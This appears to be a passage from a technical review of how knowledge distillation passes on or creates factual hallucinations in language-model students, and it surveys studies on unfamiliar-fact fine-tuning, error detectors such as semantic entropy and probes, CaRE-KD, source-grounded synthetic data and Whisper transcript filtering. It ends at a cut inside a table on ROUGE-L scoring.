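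The size of the drop varies a lot between studies. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports a drop of only 4.1 points, from 57.8% to 53.7%, in a different set-up. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) finds that teachers remain reliable after student-written text on search tasks and questions that require several facts. These tasks are closer to factual recall than competition math, although a model that can search doesn't have to rely on its memory.

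Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result in *Correcting or Continuing?*. They trained students only on math problems the students often got wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations in their main count, even though the gap between student and teacher kept shrinking during training. In a separate test of the same training program, with a weaker student and easier problems, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.2%. They suggest that on-policy training can reinforce errors when most of the student's text is wrong. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from a 30-problem test on which even the untrained student's score varied between 40% and 47%. The test in which accuracy rose also changed both the models and the difficulty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of errors in the student's text.

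### Why reasoning scores don't settle the question

Most on-policy studies measure math or coding, and a student can improve at these even when its teacher is wrong. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), students gained about as much from training problems that their teacher couldn't solve as from those it could. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026), students improved at about the same rate even when every training text contained some misleading feedback from the teacher. A rising math score therefore isn't evidence that the teacher's factual targets were true.

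A few studies look at abstention, which is closely related to hallucination. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) trained students to answer questions from a supplied passage and to abstain when the passage didn't contain the answer. The students correctly abstained on 72–73% of the unanswerable questions, about two points more than with the best competing distillation method. This measures faithfulness to the passage, so it doesn't show whether a student would abstain when asked to recall a fact it doesn't know.

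A fairly simple experiment is still missing. Researchers could teach a model a few hundred plausible false facts, distill it on-policy once with forward KL and once with reverse KL, and count how many of the falsehoods each student repeats compared with a control.

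## Why can a student hallucinate when its teacher's answers are true?

Suppose the teacher correctly gives Tomas Wrede's birth year as 1871 in the training set. The student has never seen this birth date and can't infer it from what it has learned, but training still pushes it to give a definite answer. After several thousand such examples, the student may have learned few of the dates but picked up a habit of giving one whenever it is asked.

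Leo Gao made an early version of the knowledge-gap argument in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post about training a model to imitate human experts. An expert may know more than the model, so a statement the expert has good reason to make becomes a guess when the model copies it. A stronger teacher model creates the same problem.

The argument works only if the student learns the facts slowly and learns more quickly to answer without knowing them. This habit must also carry over to questions outside the training set.

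### How fast does a model learn unfamiliar facts?

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023. They took questions and true answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

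The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, by which time a typical copy had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples were neutral, in that removing them from the dataset hardly changed the score. They did their damage later, as the model memorized them. A simple regression fits the results well:

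$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \;=\; 36.9 \;+\; 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} \;-\; 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown example lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it.

The loss extended to questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly. A copy trained only on unknown facts still got 95.6% of them right at its best point in training, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. A copy trained for just as long on well-known facts got 98.4% right, so the length of training alone can't explain the loss.

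The knowledge-gap argument is about a model that guesses when it should abstain, whereas Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured the loss of knowledge a model already had, so this result isn't quite what the argument predicts. Their experiment on abstention comes closer. They took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". After training, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with training on the true answers, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of the whole test, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Training on the true answers had therefore produced many guesses that the model could have learned to withhold.

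Fifty passes is far more than most developers would make, and the study covered only one model, which now looks old. The training answers also came from a database, not a teacher. The neutral result after a few passes may be more relevant to distillation.

### The blind guess

A model can reduce its training loss on questions it can't answer without learning any of the answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it learns a single "blind guess" that does as well as possible on all of them together:

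$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}\big(P(y),s_i\big)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The guess $P$ is the same for every question, and in ordinary training it matches how often each answer appears among the unfamiliar examples.

Suppose the training set gives the birth years of many obscure engineers, spread evenly over 50 years. A student that knows none of them can give each year a probability of 2%, for a loss of about 3.9 per answer. If it keeps half its probability for "I don't know", each year gets 1% and the loss rises to 4.6. Training therefore teaches the student not to say "I don't know", even though every year in the data is correct. The student will then name a plausible year from the same period when asked about another obscure engineer.

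Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B. In one multiple-choice experiment, they arranged the data so that the correct answers were spread evenly over all four letters for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions drifted toward an even split between B and C.

They also trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained only on true answers, and gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and learned to abstain on such questions. The third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, and abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, so the effect depends on which questions have "I don't know" answers, not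 on how many do.

This is a problem for distillation because a teacher abstains based on its own knowledge, not the student's. A well-behaved teacher says "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, and the student probably lacks that fact too. But the teacher also confidently states many facts that the student doesn't know. If Kang and colleagues are right, the student learns to respond to questions it can't answer with a mixture of abstentions and plausible inventions.

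They found a similar problem in reward models, which score a language model's text during reinforcement learning. They trained one reward model on texts written by GPT-3.5 and another on texts from Llama 2 7B, the model they were training. An automatic fact-checker labeled both sets. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar topics, presumably because it had been trained on high scores for claims it couldn't verify. When the language model was trained with this reward model, 53% of the claims in its biographies were true, compared with 64% when it was trained with the other. For plot summaries of books and films, the figures were 54% and 80%.

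### When a whole type of fact is new

The strongest recent evidence that the damage spreads comes from Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, so that they could control exactly what a model knew. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, contains direct questions about these facts and reasoning tasks based on them, such as judging whether two people's majors belong to the same field.

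Dang and colleagues first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts about 2,000 of the people by training it on many rewordings of short biographies. They used half of these people for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The model did not learn about the remaining 1,000 people before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the baseline model only on known people. In each variant, they replaced the known people with unknown ones for one type of fact, such as birth years, and left the other three types unchanged.

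After three passes, accuracy on test questions of the changed type was less than half the baseline's, although the model had already learned all of those facts. Accuracy also fell on the other types and on questions about real people and places.

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts within one type. Accuracy fell slowly at first when they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training set, but it fell steeply, even with a small number of unknown facts, when they removed the known ones. A developer who measures only the overall share of unfamiliar answers could easily miss a type of fact that is entirely new to the student. For example, a training set on the history of engineering might be 95% familiar, and the other 5% might be all its questions about engineers' birth years.

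This seems to conflict with the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that unfamiliar facts are harmless for the first few passes. Model size may explain part of the difference. The test facts may also have been unusually fragile, since the model had learned them only shortly before and from as few as five rewordings. Dang and colleagues report the same patterns with real facts from Gekhman and colleagues' question set, so the effect isn't limited to invented people. They also repeated key experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

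One proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. To answer a question about Wrede's birth year, the model has to draw on the tokens of his name. Training on unknown facts reduced attention to the name, and accuracy fell more where attention fell further. If the name doesn't help during training, it makes sense that the model would rely more on the rest of the question, which is the same for every engineer, and so give an answer that is close to a blind guess.

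The evidence that lost attention causes the errors is less clear. Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers, which prevented much of the accuracy loss. But on the questions about real people and places, accuracy improved even though attention to the names fell further than without the penalty, so something else about the attention layers must matter too.

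The loss in accuracy spread more to a task with similar wording than to one with the same meaning. Training on a reasoning task about unknown people left accuracy on that task 25.6% lower than training on known people did. The gap was 16.6% on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7% on a task with the same meaning but different wording.

Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts of all four types and then finished with known facts, which made up 20% of the data. The model's accuracy recovered to nearly that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing in the same known facts at random worked less well.

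### Style without knowledge

Worries about the knowledge gap grew in 2023, when developers were training open models on conversations with ChatGPT and reporting results close to ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained such students from GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

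Factual tests gave a different picture. These are scores on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's short answers to similar questions | 22% | 27% |

Training on conversations widened the students' accuracy gap with ChatGPT, which scored 31%, but made them sound much more like it. As the training data grew, the share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, matching ChatGPT's. When asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, one student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its claims were wrong. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4 showed a similar preference as a judge.

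Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers may want to avoid imitating better models, since doing so trains a student to guess. Their table doesn't fully support this, because the students in the last row also learned from a stronger model's factual answers, and they improved. The example questions behind that dataset cover subjects like the first Harry Potter film, so LLaMA may already have been able to answer many of the questions and learned mainly to answer briefly. Format may also explain part of the drop in the middle row. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks, and scoring that requires an exact short answer will penalize a chatty one.

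Distillation has changed since then. He and colleagues used 60 billion tokens for mid-training, 400 times the largest ChatGPT dataset, and their distilled students gained some factual recall. Students also now start from much better base models and often learn from the teacher's probabilities. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026), ordinary forward-KL distillation raised a small Qwen3 student's MMLU-Pro score from 29.7% to 45.8% and a Gemma student's from 34.4% to 38.9%. Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate gains in knowledge, but copying a stronger model no longer normally lowers factual scores.

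### A stronger model's answers or the student's own?

If unfamiliar training text causes hallucinations, a student might hallucinate less when trained on its own answers than on a stronger model's. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) compared the two using questions about a Samsung television manual in *Winning Big with Small Models*. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B each write 416 questions and answers based on passages from the manual, and GPT-4o corrected both sets. They then trained a copy of Llama-3-8B on each set.

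The two students did about equally well. In human ratings of 100 answers, the one trained on GPT-4o's text hallucinated in 9 and the one trained on Llama's own text in 7. The original Llama hallucinated in 13 and GPT-4o in 9. With so few answers, these differences could be due to chance.

In a second, more informative experiment, Lewis and colleagues measured how surprising each model's question and answer for each passage were to the original Llama. They used these scores to build two training sets, one favoring less surprising examples and the other more surprising ones. Half of each set came from GPT-4o and half from Llama. The manual supported 91.0% of the claims in the answers of the student trained on the less surprising set and 88.3% for the other student, a small but statistically significant difference. GPT-4o's greater ability can't explain this difference, since it supplied half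 of both sets, but the more surprising examples may also have been worse.

The manual supplied the facts in all of these tests, so the study measures faithfulness. "Unfamiliar" therefore describes the text more than the knowledge in it. For answers from memory, Gekhman and colleagues cite *FLAME* (2024), which compared training text that a model wrote unaided with text it wrote using retrieved documents. The model trained on the text written with documents was less factual. This fits the knowledge-gap argument well, but Lewis and colleagues point out that the documents were available during training but not testing, which could cause hallucinations by itself.

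### Students that fail where their teachers succeed

Zhan and colleagues also made students collapse by using reinforcement learning to make their teachers "undistillable". They rewarded the teachers for giving correct answers in text to which a small model would assign a low probability. The modified Gemma teacher scored 79.1% on a common-sense test, slightly higher than before, but its student's score fell from 68.9% to 27.6%.

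After distillation, the students failed some questions that they had solved before. In one common pattern, a student reached the correct answer, began an unnecessary check ("Wait, let me verify") and switched to a wrong one. Given the same partial answers, the teachers stayed correct 89–95% of the time, so the students usually weren't repeating a mistake that their teachers would have made at that point.

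The percentage covers only this pattern. Other students gave fluent false answers to factual questions, which Zhan and colleagues think may reflect overconfidence copied from the teacher. Because they built these teachers to be bad for students, the results don't show how often ordinary distillation fails this way.

Some released models show a milder version of the problem. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested students that had learned to reason at length from a stronger model's worked solutions. The first four in the table learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the last learned from a larger Qwen3 model.

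| Student | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2% | 64.3 → 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4% | 64.1 → 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9% | 63.2 → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9% | 74.1 → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2% | 60.6 → 62.3% |

Every student lost accuracy on at least one of the tests. R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA and 79.0% on TriviaQA, well above its students' scores.

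Inheritance is very unlikely to explain all of the largest drop. R1 gets 21% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and the small Llama student lost 16 points. To lose them only on questions that R1 gets wrong, the student would have had to answer about three quarters of those questions correctly before distillation. But it answered only 63% of all questions correctly then, and the ones R1 misses are presumably harder than average.

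The knowledge gap may not be the main cause either, since training of this kind concentrates on math, logic and code and so teaches few new facts. Yao and colleagues found that some students went around in circles, trying the same flawed idea in different words until they ran out of space. This accounted for 10–18% of the wrong answers of one distilled Qwen model, compared with about 6% for a model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The distilled students they checked were also worse calibrated than before. (The paper reports that signs of uncertainty disappear from the models' internal activations too, but nearly all of the accuracies in that test are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which makes the result hard to trust.)

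In the study by Yao and colleagues, all four models trained with both worked solutions and reinforcement learning did slightly better on facts than their non-reasoning counterparts. The study compared released models instead of training new ones, so differences in data could be responsible. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of this combined training as still in dispute. Long reasoning doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more than others overall, but one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

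A drop in a student's factual score therefore does not by itself show that the student inherited its teacher's errors. A developer would also have to check whether the teacher gives the same false answers, and compare the student with a control. If the teacher answers correctly, the student's error probably has another source. The source affects the choice of remedy, because filtering every false answer out of the training set would still leave all the true answers that the student has no way of knowing.

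## Can unreliable teacher answers be detected and left out?

A developer who wants to keep a teacher's false answers out of a training set first has to find them, usually without knowing the right answers. The teacher's uncertainty as it writes, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, and a check against an outside source such as an encyclopedia can all help.

The teacher's guess about Tomas Wrede is fairly easy to catch, because the teacher gives 1874 a probability of only 22% and its ten repeated answers include eight different years. But if it gave 1874 a probability of 95%, the guess would look just like its correct answer for Einstein's birth year. Only a check against the obituary would then catch the error.

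### Uncertainty and agreement

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the probability that the teacher gave to the tokens it wrote. Agreement takes more work to measure. The usual method, semantic entropy, sorts repeated answers into groups with the same meaning and computes

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}P(c)\log P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The ten answers about Wrede have a semantic entropy of about 2.9 bits. Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero, whether they are true or false.

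Tan and colleagues counted how often models give the same false answer 16 times out of 16, and also tested whether standard detectors catch such errors. They compared four models on trivia and science questions, using one test set for errors that vary between samples and another for self-consistent errors. The scores below are AUROCs, which measure the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

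| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy is very good at detecting errors that vary from sample to sample, but it can't detect self-consistent ones. In most of the tests, it did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors, because they never vary, while correct answers sometimes vary a little. A developer who dropped the answers with the highest semantic entropy would keep nearly all of the self-consistent errors and lose some correct answers. Averaging several answers, as Cui and Pei did, doesn't remove self-consistent errors either.

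The probes do much better, but they still need outside information. A probe is a small classifier, and Tan and colleagues trained theirs on answers they had already marked right or wrong against a reference. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

The method in the last row of the table adds a second language model, which reads the first model's answer. Another probe scores the second model's activations, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama3.1-70B as the second model, and to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B. The second model helps because two models rarely repeat the same false answer consistently.

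A real training set contains both kinds of error. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tested semantic entropy on ordinary mixtures of errors by small models from five families. Its average AUROC was 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on open-ended questions from MMLU, which depend more on reasoning. At 0.80, the detector ranks a wrong answer as more reliable than a correct one in about one pair in five. The method also takes a lot of compute, because they drew 32 answers to each question and comparing every answer with every other takes about a thousand comparisons.

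The teacher's uncertainty is still informative on average, so Switch Distillation by He and colleagues relies on it. But an entropy filter would let many false answers through if the teacher is overconfident, as Zhan and colleagues suspect their teachers were.

### CaRE-KD

CaRE-KD (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, *Distilling What Matters*, 2026) attempts to build these signals into training. It adjusts how the student copies the teacher at each token and skips some updates.

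The first step measures confidence. For a teacher distribution $q$ over a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, with entropy $H(q)$, confidence is

$$c(q)=1-\frac{H(q)}{\log|V|}$$

The training program computes $c(p)$ for the student's distribution in the same way. Confidence is 1 when all the probability is on one token and 0 when every token is equally likely.

The second step compares the two and chooses the loss:

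$$\mathcal{L}=g\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+(1-g)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

In the "hard" version, $g$ is 1 if the teacher is at least as confident as the student, and the student learns by forward KL. Otherwise $g$ is 0 and the student learns by reverse KL, which is meant to keep it away from the many unlikely tokens to which an uncertain teacher gives some probability.

A "soft" version sets $g$ to a sigmoid of the difference in confidence minus a small margin. This version never turns forward KL fully on or off. The difference can only range from -1 to 1, so with the paper's best margin of 0.05, the weight on forward KL stays between about 26% and 72%.

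The third step, which Sengupta and colleagues call Revival, decides whether to skip the update. The training program runs each model several times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and measures how much the runs disagree:

$$I=H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}q_n\Big)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(q_n)$$

If half the runs assign all their probability to 1871 and the other half assign all of it to 1874, $I$ is 1 bit. If every run splits its probability evenly between the two years, $I$ is zero, because the runs all give the same distribution. The program averages $I$ over all the tokens in a text to get a score. It skips the update when the teacher's score is high relative to its earlier scores and the student's score is low relative to its own.

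### How a confident error gets through

Suppose the teacher gives the false year 1874 a probability of 95% and spreads the rest evenly over ten other years. The student gives 1874 only 5% and splits the rest evenly over the same ten years. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the teacher's confidence is 0.97 and the student's is 0.77, so the hard gate selects forward KL. The student then learns the false year faster, because the upward push on 1874 is 0.90 under forward KL, compared with about 0.28 under reverse KL.

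Revival doesn't help either. If the teacher gives 1874 in every run, its disagreement score is close to zero and the update goes ahead.

Even the teacher's original guess, with 22% on 1874, might go undetected, because each dropout run could produce roughly the same spread of years, keeping $I$ low although the entropy is high. Averaging over tokens also weakens the signal, so in a 20-token answer, disagreement about the year counts for only a twentieth of its value. And the rule applies only when the student is fairly confident, which is unlikely for a fact it has never seen. Revival mostly preserves the student's existing answers, which is useful when they are correct.

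### Does CaRE-KD make students more factual?

Sengupta and colleagues trained five students on Dolly and had OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini score their answers for factuality from 0 to 100 against reference answers. In the main experiment, the students trained partly on text they had generated themselves. The "static" baselines in the table, reverse KL and two blends, each use the same loss at every token.

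| Student | Forward KL | Best static rival | CaRE-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 16.7 | 19.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.7 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| OPT-125M | 15.5 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 27.9 | 35.3 | 33.8 |

CaRE-KD scored higher than forward KL for every student, and higher than the best static alternative for three of the five. It also outperformed the best static alternative for the same three students when training used only fixed text. That alternative was usually skewed reverse KL, which compares the student with a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and its own. Averaged over the five students, CaRE-KD scored 22.8 and skewed reverse KL 22.5, so most of the benefit over forward KL doesn't require a gate.

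All of these scores are low, as even 35 falls in the judge's band for largely incorrect answers. Most of the models are also old and weak, which is where Sengupta and colleagues expect the method to help most. OPT-125M, which they count among the clearest successes, was a clear success only on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference. On factuality, it scored 1.7 points below the best rival.

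They also tested whether Revival picks out text on which the teacher is less factual. With the OpenLLaMA teacher, factuality averaged 25.2 where the rule fired and 28.6 where it didn't. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and a second check gave p = 0.26, so they don't claim that the rule selects the teacher's less factual text. Even if the difference is real, it is small, and a developer who skipped those updates would keep teacher text only slightly more factual than the text they discarded.

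Another result counts against the idea that Revival works by removing bad targets. When Sengupta and colleagues added it to plain forward KL, average ROUGE-L fell for all five students, by 3.9 points for Gemma. Forward KL trains a student to cover every output to which the teacher gives meaningful probability, so removing unreliable targets should help it most. With CaRE-KD's own loss, Revival raised the average for all five. The paper reports no control that skips the same number of updates at random, so some of the gain might come from training less on a small dataset.

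The students also became more confident without becoming more accurate. The default GPT-2 student trained with CaRE-KD had an average confidence of 0.79, compared with 0.67 after forward KL, but predicted about the same share of next tokens correctly. Its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.34 instead of 0.22. Sengupta and colleagues argue that a test that accepts only one next token penalizes any confident model. This argument is fair for open-ended writing but less so for birth years, where only one token is right.

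Revival's extra runs make training slower. With three runs per model, training OpenLLaMA-3B for one pass through Dolly took 42% longer. The increase was 106% for chat data, 148% for math and 170% for code. A developer might do better to use that extra computing time to check answers against a source.

### Checking against a source

An outside check can remove errors even when the teacher is confident. *What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) measured the effect of such a check in a different field, text-to-image generation, by comparing students trained on the same prompts with and without a check on the teacher's images. With the check, the student gained 5.7 points on the paper's main test and scored higher than a single attempt by its teacher. The gain was largest where the teacher was weakest.

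A checker can compare a generated image with its prompt. A birth year is harder to check because the question doesn't contain the information needed to verify it. The developer needs a document that gives the answer, and one way to guarantee this is to choose the document first and have the teacher write questions and texts about it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, did this at Tencent with about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. Their teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, extracted 312.7 million single facts from the articles, including table rows and list entries. It then compared each fact with the passage it came from and discarded those the passage didn't support. Finally, it wrote summaries, rewrites, continuations and questions around the remaining facts. Wang and colleagues checked 500 articles themselves and found that 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct.

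The same model extracts the facts, checks them and writes the texts. But the check depends much less on the teacher's own knowledge, because the prompt includes the passage and the teacher only has to judge whether the passage supports a statement. The check in effect tests faithfulness to the passage rather than factuality, so the developer relies on Wikipedia being accurate.

Wang and colleagues then continued training two base models on 20 billion tokens of this text. They compared the results with those of two existing methods, WRAP and Nemotron-CC, which have a model rewrite passages from the same articles without first listing the facts. The table shows accuracy on two sets of factual questions.

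| Training text | SimpleQA Verified, 7B | SimpleQA Verified, 32B | PopQA, 7B | PopQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.95% | 5.78% | 23.06% | 29.17% |
| WRAP | 4.22% | 7.20% | 25.74% | 32.46% |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.16% | 7.24% | 26.42% | 33.01% |
| AFCS | 6.17% | 9.08% | 29.80% | 37.22% |

AFCS scored best in every column of the results table. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard questions, it improved the 7-billion-parameter model by about 2.2 points over its base, while the rival methods improved it by less than 0.3.

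It is unclear how much of this comes from the check. A model that rewrites a whole passage tends to keep the main events and leave out exact dates, minor figures and rows in tables. In articles with at least 100 facts, the AFCS texts covered 82.5% of the facts, compared with 61.2% for WRAP and 66.5% for Nemotron-CC. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to wider coverage, more repetitions of each fact and a variety of formats. None of these involves checking for errors, and the rival methods also had a source passage. The experiment is good evidence for starting from a source but only weak evidence that the verification step helps on its own.

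Some similar-sounding methods use no outside source. In *DRAG* (Chen, Myrzakhan and colleagues, 2025), the teacher writes the "evidence" itself, although the paper describes the method as distilling retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. The program ranks the teacher's snippets by their similarity to the question and by the teacher's own assessment of their relevance, then puts the highest-ranked ones in the student's prompt. The student's weights never change, so this isn't distillation in the sense used here.

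With 20 snippets from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 42% to 93%. Chen and colleagues told the teacher not to give the answer away but acknowledge that it might do so anyway, and the 51-point gain suggests that it often came close to doing so. The student's accuracy also depended heavily on the teacher. On medical questions, the same student scored 73.6% with evidence from GPT-4o and 61.6% with evidence from Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the teacher consistently gave 1874 as Wrede's birth year, it would write that date down as evidence, and no step in DRAG would compare it with a real document.

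### What filtering throws away

Even with a good filter, deleting the bad answers can remove examples that the student needs, as in speech recognition.

Whisper is an open speech recognizer from OpenAI, and developers have trained several smaller or newer models on its transcripts. Whisper tends to output sentences that nobody spoke. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested the large-v3 version on clips whose correct transcript is empty. It produced words for 26 of 42 clips of room tone and 97% of 600 music clips. A typical output is "thank you for watching".

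Developers who distill Whisper usually filter out hallucinated transcripts. Distil-Whisper selected transcripts by word error rate, and NVIDIA ran its Granary dataset through a hallucination filter. Zolkepli argues that this removes the bad transcripts without teaching the student to avoid the same error. When the teacher produces a nonsense transcript for a clip without speech, the filter drops both the clip and the transcript. The student is then left with almost no examples in which the correct output is empty, so it doesn't learn to output nothing for silence.

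Cutting recordings into segments of speech has a similar effect. Zolkepli found clear hallucinations in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which isn't cut into segments of speech, and in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which is. Both collections draw on YouTube.

The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli bases it on published descriptions of the pipelines. He didn't train one student on filtered transcripts and another on unfiltered ones, and his benchmark doesn't include Distil-Whisper or the models trained on Granary. A student trained on unfiltered transcripts might well do worse, since it would learn the invented sentences. The better remedy is to keep the clip and replace its transcript with an empty one.

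Adding audio without speech to the training data may make a model miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that people might really say, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It had apparently learned to write less in general rather than to recognize silence.

To solve this, Zolkepli added synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper often invents, each with its correct transcript. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these recordings. The model trained with them wrote fewer words for real audio without speech in 31 pairs and recovered more spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, but its error rate across 58 languages rose. Removing the recordings also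 raised the share of examples with an empty transcript from 47% to 77%, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from these phrases and how much came from having more speech.

Other traits can survive filtering too. A Llama student was trained on a Qwen model's answers after a classifier had removed every text it flagged as touching on topics that China censors. The student still denied about 35% of documented facts on those topics, up from 1%.

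### Are the deleted questions lessons in abstention?

For a factual question, "I don't know" is the equivalent of an empty transcript. If a developer has 10,000 questions and drops the 2,000 on which the teacher is most uncertain, the remaining answers are more accurate, but none of them is "I don't know". If Kang and colleagues are right about blind guesses, the student will learn to always give a definite answer, such as a year, even when it doesn't know.

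A corpus written from source documents has the same gap, because every question comes from a passage that answers it. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes such a corpus, made from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. Its developers made 20% of the question-and-answer examples end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge, reasoning that the model would otherwise learn to always answer. They credit part of their models' factual precision to this choice.

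This argument fits the earlier experiments on abstention, but the paper's two data ablations don't test it directly. One replaces the corpus with other text, and the other removes the written reasoning, which includes markers of certainty and doubt. Removing the written reasoning lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 9.1 points but its factual recall by only 0.5, which suggests that training text can affect how a model handles doubtful claims without much changing how many facts it knows.

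A developer could therefore keep the 2,000 uncertain questions and change their answers to "I don't know". The abstention experiment by Gekhman and colleagues suggests that this would prevent many wrong answers but also lose some right ones. The loss could be larger in distillation, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would flag many true answers, and each of those would teach the student to abstain on a question it might have learned to answer. The labels would also depend on what the teacher knows rather than what the student knows.

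*Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a way to keep more of each example. The model trains on texts in which it answers a question and then checks its answer. The hallucinated part stays in the text but doesn't count toward the loss, so the model learns to check a false answer without learning to write it. This reduced false answers in several model families, and the models still answered most questions. But the developer has to know which parts are false, so a confident error that no detector flags would remain a training target.

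## How does a language model grade factuality?

A developer who has trained a student needs to know how many of its answers are true. People can check them, but this is slow and expensive. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) reports that human annotation cost about $4 per short biography, so checking 6,500 would have cost $26,000. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output.

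### Why not count matching words?

Older automatic measures compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ words and the reference has $n$, the score is

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference is "Tomas Wrede was born in 1871".

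| Student's answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Tomas Wrede was born in 1871 | 1.00 |
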